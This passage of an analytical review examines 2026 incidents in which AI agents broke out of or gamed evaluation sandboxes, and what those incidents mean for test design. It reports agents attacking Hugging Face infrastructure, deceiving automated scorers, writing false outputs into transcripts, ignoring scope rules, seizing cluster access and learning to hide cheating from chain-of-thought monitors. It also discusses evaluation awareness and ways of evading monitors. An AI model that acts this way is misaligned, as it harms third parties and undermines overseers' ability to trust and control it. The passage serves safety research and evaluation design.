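The boundary rules were least effective on the models with the highest starting rates. According to 杨, the rules brought the newest models down to about 2% or less. These models had started at 21–32%, so their rates fell by at least about 90%. The 68% reduction must therefore belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

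With all three measures in place, five of the six models had no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had 0.1%, or one or two scenarios. A model with no cases in this test could still misuse outside material occasionally, so Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall" goes too far. A model with a true rate of 0.18% would have about a 5% chance of showing no cases in 1,700 independent scenarios, yet it would be expected to misuse outside material 18 times in 10,000 equally tempting runs. 杨 reports that Anthropic warns against treating these measures as a substitute for configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

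OpenAI found an even larger effect in a test it built after the Hugging Face incident. It compared the short, generic system prompts (standing instructions) it normally uses for research models with a harness and system prompt from one of its products. With the product's harness and prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, sometimes more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report gives the size of the reduction but not the underlying rates. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, we can't tell which one mattered. Codex's prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so the prompt probably accounts for much of the reduction.

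It is also unclear whether the agents in the new test could read one another's messages. OpenAI says such messages helped cause the July incident, so a test of agents working alone might overstate how much protection the product's instructions would have provided.

Developers test so many agents that a hundredfold reduction in the attack rate can still leave a problem. For example, if 5% of agents attacked infrastructure under the research prompt, a test of 20,000 agents would include 1,000 attackers. If 0.05% did so under the product's prompt, there would still be 10. Ten may be enough to be a problem if they can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

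Results from bare research prompts therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a product will behave, because they may overstate its misbehaviour by a factor of 100 or more. But they are the right results for judging the danger inside a developer's own research environment, where models run with those same prompts. They may also be closer to what a customer would see after building a new harness without instructions about boundaries. The opposite mistake is to test a model with a carefully written prompt and attribute its good behaviour to the model itself.

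### Do models behave because they suspect a test?

The main objection to all these tests is evaluation awareness. If newer models are better at recognising a test, they may behave well in Siren and worse elsewhere.

There is plenty of evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a careful model might consider it in real work too. But if a model considers it in nearly every test, testers have very few runs to learn from in which it didn't.

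Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, mainly because it measures something narrower. cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

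cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how often awareness affects the model's choices but gives little or no estimate of how the choices change. A suspicious model might decline to use a credential that it would otherwise have taken, or it might just mention its suspicion and carry on.

If Mythos 5.2 were just as willing as Mythos 5 to use outside material but never did so when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% is high enough to allow this. If suspicion changed its behaviour in only 43% of scenarios, the rate would be about 22%, and something else would have to explain most of the improvement. Both awareness figures come from other tests, so neither can settle how much of the improvement in this test is due to suspicion.

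Evaluation awareness can't explain most of the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in Siren, unless Opus 5.5 is much more suspicious there than in the audits. Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use in Siren was at least eight times Opus 5.5's, but awareness shaped their choices in almost the same share of audit transcripts (35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5). The large effect of the boundary rules also suggests that something besides awareness affects behavior, since a model that always behaved well when it suspected a test would have little room to improve.

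A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make results look worse. Mythos 5 published its malicious package partly because it had decided that the internet was simulated. Testers who record every such suspicion as evaluation awareness could miss that some make a model more careful and others make it more reckless.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult because the machine an agent runs on can reveal the test even when the task is realistic. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

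Comparing runs of the same test in which the model does and doesn't suspect it is being tested is easier, but it can mislead because the scenarios with the most obvious bait may be both the most tempting and the easiest to recognise as tests. A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change the model's suspicion, for example by suppressing the internal activity associated with it, and then measure whether the model goes out of bounds more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

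Developers can also monitor models after testing. Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. But the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST. IST argues that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. A short review could miss such behaviour even if the model didn't suspect it was being tested, because long runs with network access are hard to reproduce in a day.

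### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

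Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for a bad result like this one than for a good one. If models tend to behave better when they suspect a test, a model that fails anyway is probably at least as bad in real use. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks its surroundings are fake, and outsiders can't rule that out for GPT-6.1 without the transcripts. Shelving the model was still the cautious choice, since Mythos 5 had shown that a model can mistake real systems for fake ones.

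OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The delay in this case was short. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Its release is harder to interpret than the earlier decision, because a model can meet the standard either by staying within bounds more reliably or by getting better at recognising when OpenAI is testing it.

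## What the cases share, where they differ and how they are read

The main cases of 2026 differ most in how the agents got online and in how long it took anyone to notice:

| Case | Model | Purpose of the run | Internet access | Score or mistaken target | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Measure ability | Not reported | Score | METR | Found during scoring |
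| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6 | Measure web research | Allowed | Score | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Measure hacking | Blocked | Score | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days until OpenAI saw the link |
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic | Four Claude models | Measure hacking | Open by mistake | Both | Anthropic | Up to 7 months |
| Irregular's test for OpenAI | Unnamed | Measure hacking | Open by mistake | Mistaken target | Irregular | Not reported |
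| Irregular's test for Meta | Unnamed | Measure hacking | Open by mistake | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Irregular's tests for Google | Gemini | Measure hacking | Open by mistake | Mistaken target | Not reported | About 2 months |
| AISI's July test | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Compare two cyber ranges | Allowed | Both | AISI | Up to 3 days |
| German wiki | Unnamed OpenAI models | Apparently web research | Reading only | Score | Moderators, then outside researchers | 3 weeks, then 3½ months |
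| Medicare portal | Internal OpenAI model | Training | Not reported | Neither: data for its task | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |

### Gaming a scorer, crossing a barrier and using an open path

In METR's tests and on BrowseComp, the agents gamed the test without leaving the test environment. A more secure sandbox would not have made METR's scores any more reliable. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the scorer has to "resist gaming or subversion" by the model it is grading.

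Only the Hugging Face case clearly involved agents crossing a working barrier. The wiki case is borderline, because the agents posted through requests that were supposed to be read-only.

In Irregular's and AISI's tests, the agents used an open path. Irregular stressed that its cases did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That fits Anthropic's finding that its models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. The simplicity of these methods isn't very reassuring, though, because a much less capable model could use them.

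EDRM (2026), a group for legal-technology specialists, warns against confusing out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape. AISI's case illustrates the difference. No agent tried to leave the sandbox, but the case involved the most elaborate deception of real people of all the cases.

One incident can also combine these patterns. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to fool a scorer, and the agents crossed the barrier along the way.

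### Conditions that keep coming up

Blocked or impossible tasks are the most common condition the cases share. They occurred in ExploitGym, in two of Anthropic's four incidents and in several of OpenAI's training runs. Faulty prompts also made some of AISI's tasks look impossible. Long runs are common too. Anthropic's seven affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Some of OpenAI's agents ran for days on ExploitGym, whose designers had allowed two hours per task.

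Agents found one another through shared services: a package repository at OpenAI, GitHub in AISI's test, and public wikis. Review usually came late because nobody was watching the runs with a purpose-built monitor.

Several cases also share unclear scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents listed which systems were in scope, and AISI's had no rules about using the internet. ExploitGym is an important exception. Its instructions limited agents to the intended flaw, as METR found, and the agents knowingly broke that rule.

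These conditions may also be common in hacking tests where nothing goes wrong. If 80% of all hacking tests have long budgets, about 80% of incidents will involve long budgets even if the length makes no difference. Impossible tasks can be compared with a baseline, since unsolved tasks came up on the message board far more often than their share of ExploitGym would predict. To test scope, Anthropic changed the instructions in its replays and measured the effect. Nobody has published a similar comparison for late review.

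### What the counts permit

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. This ratio is not evidence about the models. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of AISI's 10 runs and one of Anthropic's six.

Anthropic's pool covers many different evaluations and includes every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it had any reason to. AISI ran its agents on just two ranges, with internet access throughout. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action against outsiders, including failed attempts. AISI's count would probably be much lower under Anthropic's definition.

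Anthropic's later search shows how much the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company had already found a seventh affected run before it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found no other case as serious, so the rate became seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added training runs, logs from sub-agents and many tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. Claude reviewed only the 2% or so of transcripts that showed enough sign of internet access. The seventh run also can't simply be added to the original six, because it came from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

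In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, a few percent at most. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began to spread joined it. These agents were reading one another's messages, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

To compare models, a tester needs to give them the same task and network and use the same definition of a violation. Anthropic did this with a simulated hacking task based on the malicious-package case. The task's only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's simulated exercises, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, so the ranking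 may hold in other settings, but the percentages won't, because the newer models' rates differed between the tests by a factor of 30 or more.

### Lists contain what people looked for

Most of these break-ins became public after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, although the earliest dates from January. The disclosure led other companies to search their records, which partly explains the run of reports in the summer and autumn. Companies that haven't searched may have had break-ins they don't know about.

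METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the best-known tally, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also gives a total of 44 for METR's May report, so the list doesn't include the July attack.

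| Source of the incident | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Almost half of the cases come from Anthropic's own documents, and none come from public documents by Google or Meta. This reflects how much Anthropic publishes, since METR included a public case only if the description was detailed enough. A company could therefore reduce its number of listed cases by writing vaguer reports.

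METR also picked its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. If it had listed them all, the total would be above 126. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as Siren. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity within each grade, although seven of the listed incidents involve that model.

None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that did so would be the least likely to be listed. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The listed incidents are good evidence that agents from several developers behave this way, but the total can't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

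### Did the agents just do what they were asked?

People who accept the same facts still disagree about what they mean. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's counting, says OpenAI's agent simply cheated and had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

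A lot of evidence supports this. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had any goal beyond its assigned task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly took data about benchmarks, whereas a criminal with that much access would have taken other things.

But the agents in that attack had instructions not to do what they did, and some acknowledged this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, though nobody had asked them to. Woodward commented the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, five weeks before METR published these details.

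Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied in the same article that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Much of his disagreement with Woodward is about the word "rogue", because he doesn't claim that the model had malicious goals of its own. He thinks the word is fair for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended.

### Was it just bad security?

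Another view is that the testers failed at ordinary security. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world entirely, though he didn't know the details of the setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring of agents' whole sequences of actions. Later evidence supported them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

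The argument is even stronger for Irregular's tests, because one supplier's open connection led to break-ins by models from four developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures.

Bad security doesn't explain why models behave differently on the same network. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Bad security also doesn't explain cheating by agents that never left their sandboxes. After July, Anthropic moved away from the view that security was to blame, conceding that its models were not "perfectly aligned", as TechSpot reported.

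### Misalignment that training reinforced

OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face incident "misaligned behavior", a term that doesn't imply malice. The best evidence that training is a cause is that OpenAI found cheats that had earned rewards. The behaviour isn't confined to hacking. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after describing the practice as unethical, which is hard to explain as a model doing what a hacking test asks.

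OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This claim is less convincing. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over ExploitGym, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent, and its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. By July, the combination was likely whenever OpenAI ran this benchmark on a large scale.

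The evidence about training is also weaker outside OpenAI. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on. It concluded that its training tasks probably don't directly encourage biased reasoning, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. More alignment training reduced the problem, but that doesn't show what caused it.

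Models' tendency to misbehave clearly depends a great deal on the setting as well as on training. A product's harness and instructions could make OpenAI's models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Calling the models misaligned doesn't explain that difference, and it also explains little about the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to end its task.

### How serious a warning was it?

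Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. She compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it.

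METR worries about a "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. When it compiled its list, METR thought agents were far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, and agents running another model reused key material that earlier agents had left behind. That is a worrying step toward a rogue deployment.

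The agents made little effort to hide from people, which fits less well. They wrote openly about their plans and mainly tried to deceive an automated scorer. Some ended their own runs early to help the others, which is the opposite of trying to stay in operation. Still, the false outputs they made for the scorer also ended up in the transcripts that METR's investigators read, so agents wouldn't need entirely new techniques to start deceiving people.

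Cotra's forecast depends on whether future agents will have the same motives, and METR's investigation couldn't settle that. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the investigation was "way too narrowly scoped" for this reason. The investigation also excluded the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19, which is probably the best evidence of how far they would go.

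## What the incidents imply for the design of evaluations

Testers can fix their tests without knowing why agents misbehave. Most of the failures had an identifiable source: a task had no solution, a prompt contained false information, a connection was open, or staff saw an alert and let the run continue. Developers and testing bodies have announced fixes for most of these problems. The evidence that the fixes work is uneven, and some of it comes from replaying the incidents that prompted them.

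### Making sure an honest agent can pass

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend supplying an automatic solver, a program that completes the task in the intended way, to show that the task can be solved. If the solver fails, something in the setup is broken. They also suggest checking trial runs for odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

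Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each hacking task is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the target became unreachable partway through the run, so a check beforehand would not have been enough. Testers also need to check the target during the run and give the agent a way to quit.

When Anthropic changed its research model's instructions to include a way to quit, the model always quit soon after losing its target. But when Anthropic restarted the run from a later point, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns in only 40% of replays. This suggests that the option works best before an agent has committed to another plan.

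Giving credit for quitting can reward an agent that does nothing. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Anthropic's version of credit for quitting required the model to justify its decision, which is a sensible safeguard if someone checks the justification.

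Solvable tasks matter even more in training than in evaluation. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This is strong evidence that faulty training tasks can cause this behaviour, although a normal training run would contain a much smaller, but not negligible, share of them. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems, including cheating and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

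### Auditing the benchmarks themselves

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It distinguishes *task validity* (an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested) from *outcome validity* (a passing score shows the agent succeeded). They surveyed 17 widely used benchmarks, then assessed ten of them, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

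The researchers then measured how much some of the flaws affected scores. KernelBench, which tests how well agents write code for graphics chips, overstated their success by 31 percentage points. Using the checklist on CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate by 33 points. But applying a checklist takes people's time, and they have to repeat the work whenever a benchmark changes.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, automated benchmark auditing. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) described an early version in April, in which the team's agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a fuller audit of ten benchmarks using a tool called BenchJack.

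BenchJack has a coding agent map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for eight known types of flaw, and then try to build an attack that passes without doing the work. The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. OSWorld was among the nine, so its 73% in April had understated how far it could be gamed.

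These scores show how little protection a benchmark would offer against a model that had learned to look for flaws. They don't measure how often models cheat, because an agent that never looks for a flaw can earn an honest score even on a badly flawed benchmark.

The team also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but when the team ran BenchJack again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds on those four, BenchJack could successfully attack fewer than 10% of the tasks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after the first repair. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs, since a patch can't easily separate an agent from a scorer that runs in the same environment.

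The same coding tool, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so a rate of zero means only that Claude Code found no more attacks that worked. The team also offers benchmark designers a list of 30 yes-or-no questions, which is most useful before they build anything.

### Rules, names and network connections

Anthropic now asks testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may convince the model that real systems are simulated. Explicit prohibitions worked well in Anthropic's and AISI's replays, but they can't replace containment, because the ExploitGym agents knew the rules and broke them.

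Rules can also be too broad. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a guide from the US testing body CAISI, describes a prompt that banned agents from looking up any further details of a flaw, even though CAISI thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable. The new prompt allows the source code but bans published analyses and attack code. In Cybench, by contrast, CAISI had never told agents not to look up the flags. It now advises testers to list "all and only the rules" they intend to enforce. Otherwise, a model that obeys an unenforced rule gets a lower score than an equally able model that ignores it.

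Irregular already checked the names of its fictional companies against real companies and websites, but the check missed an obscure domain. Irregular plans to repeat the check before each run because people constantly register new domains. A domain ending such as .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, is safer but could make the exercise look artificial. Neither method would have prevented Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package, because that incident involved a name that nobody had taken.

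Checking the network therefore matters more than checking names. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow only one connection by default, to the service that runs the model, and require testers to verify this restriction before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for a way out of its sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

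A short trial of this kind is weak evidence that an agent won't escape. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping on each run, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will include no escapes. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic recommends testing "at length", but Irregular usually has to deliver thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Developers that want more thorough checks will have to wait longer for results or start testing earlier.

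### Containing, watching and stopping a run

Several layers of isolation help only if no single flaw lets an agent past all of them. OpenAI's outbound network controls worked on July 9, but the agent bypassed them through the package repository. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. The new rule most relevant to the July incident bars these runs from reaching the internet through another service.

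Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the agent is supposed to attack something. Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the first three of its incidents. The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but they were triggered by the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, so they would have blocked a well-behaved agent too.

A second safeguard, the "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding product, reviews an agent's actions before they happen. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's new live monitor, which looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but Anthropic built it with those incidents in mind. Anthropic also asks outside testers to give their monitors the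 scope of the exercise, so that the monitors can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

A monitor that ends a run whenever it flags an action can distort the scores. Suppose it flags one harmless action in 10,000. An agent that takes 2,000 harmless actions then has an 18% chance of being stopped by mistake. If testers count these runs as failures, the results will understate the agent's ability, especially on long tasks. Testers should report these runs separately.

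Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour, although that is much faster than OpenAI's response on July 19. Anthropic's live monitor blocks the action and ends the task before a person gets involved, which is safer if the monitor makes few mistakes.

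OpenAI and Anthropic had already been monitoring the agents their employees used more closely than the agents they were testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. But OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research runs. Anthropic also concluded that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

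### What is in place and what is promised

The table gives the position when each organisation published its plans in August 2026:

| Organisation | In place | In progress or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs; wider monitoring of chains of thought; staff on call at all hours | Tighter limits across all research clusters; safer shared services; a tool to stop whole groups of tests; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
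| Anthropic | Live monitor that blocks actions; stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests; rules for outside testers | Review of training environments that remain paused; an updated monitor for others; controls to stop employees running agents with weaker protections by accident |
| AISI | A requirement to justify internet access for each test | Finer network controls for cyber ranges; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable; an audit of past tests |
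| Irregular | Affected test disabled; logs reviewed; open connections fixed | Name checks before every run; clearer setup documents; more manual review; a white paper on good practice |

OpenAI lists some unfinished work under "Changes made", including tools it describes as still in development. Its monitoring of training also needed more work than the August report might suggest. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing its monitoring system. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

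None of the four organisations has published a comparison of how often agents left their environments before and after these changes, so most of the changes are supported more by sound security reasoning and replays than by measured results.

### Reading the transcripts

CAISI's review of its old test logs is the most detailed public account of how to search transcripts for cheating. CAISI first set AI models to flag too much, then had people check the flags and refine the criteria. Several models reviewed each transcript, and their disagreements exposed unclear criteria. The models became more reliable reviewers when CAISI gave them the intended solution, the agent's pass or fail result, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

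Human reviewers confirmed every successful cheat in CAISI's results. They found three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench's 40 tasks, and two by o3 and five by o4-mini on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models cheated successfully on a set of only 15 CVE-Bench tasks. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. The counts don't rank the models fairly, because CAISI ran some models more often than others and its reviewers may have missed cases.

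Transcript review also finds ordinary faults. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests and found refusals and problems with tools, either of which can lower a score without revealing much about ability. CAISI, AISI and other testers have since published a shared method, summarised in CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The method covers the process from preparing the logs to validating the reviewer, with examples that use Inspect Scout, a free tool AISI built with Meridian Labs.

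The method depends on complete and accurate transcripts. Anthropic's first search missed a set of them, and OpenAI's agents learned to put false outputs in theirs. Testers therefore need to compare the transcript with a second record that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic and system activity recorded from outside the sandbox. OpenAI's planned sensors on the machines that host its agents could help provide that record, unless agents gain control of those machines again, as they did in July.

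Publishing the settings and at least some of the transcripts lets outsiders check how an evaluation was run. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other testers that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they were not. A published score should come with the network rules, the number of runs flagged for cheating and how the tester counted them.

### Realism against containment

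Irregular, like AISI, argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. If a test understates the danger, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic has called for a wider debate about how to weigh this realism against the risk.

CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and it now runs coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents also had good reasons to consult documentation and an online database of factored numbers. This is a reasonable compromise for measuring skill, but OpenAI's agents exploited package installation. A fixed set of packages stored inside the sandbox would be safer than a service that fetches them on request.

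Stored copies of web pages could do the same for research tasks. They would also make scores easier to compare, which is why Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that change. But the tester has to guess which pages an agent will need, and an agent may fail because a useful page is missing.

Neither approach can measure what agents do to real people when they can act freely online. AISI's July test revealed deception that an offline test would have missed, but the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive hadn't agreed to take part. A simulated internet avoids involving people without their consent, but the results are less certain. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, Mythos 5 said it believed the situation was at least partly fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. In 76% of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it believed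 the systems were real but took the people or bots for actors. Since the situation was in fact fake, the test can't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

It is probably best to measure hacking skill separately from behaviour towards outsiders. Testers can measure skill in a sealed environment, and study behaviour in a simulation or with people who have agreed to play the targets. Live internet access would then be a rare exception, with a monitor that can stop the run. Anthropic now decides on such access case by case with its outside testers, depending on whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.

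### Could penalties teach models to hide cheating?

A developer that finds cheating in training can fix the task or penalise the model. Penalties are tempting because they don't require finding every flaw in the task, but a model can also avoid them by cheating without getting caught.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. Anthropic had a related problem in February 2026, when Mythos Preview learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments. Anthropic also tries not to train on chains of thought, though it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. When it added a live monitor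 to training, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

Other evidence suggests that agents don't inevitably hide their cheating. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, even though OpenAI had long been working to reduce cheating in training. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators are most likely to find the agents that didn't hide anything.

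Anthropic's newer models provide better evidence. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2 on Anthropic's scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely during training, so the models are unlikely to have learned to game the measurement. Their actions also improved. In coding tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing the sandbox's boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that removing faulty training environments and giving the models more practice at accepting failure helped. Both methods change what earns a reward without punishing a model for admitting what it is doing.

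The danger is greatest when a developer uses the same monitor to train a model and to measure its progress. Suppose a model cheats openly in 8% of runs and secretly in 2%, and the monitor catches only open cheating. After training with penalties, the monitor detects no cheating. The true rate is 2% if the penalties stopped all the open cheating, but 6% if they stopped only half of it and made the rest secret.

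OpenAI plans to use reward models more to discourage misaligned behaviour throughout training, so it will need a way to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it. One option is to keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never affect training. Another is to use deliberately impossible tasks, as in ImpossibleBench, which reveal cheating no matter what the model writes.

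## Independent investigation, disclosure and law

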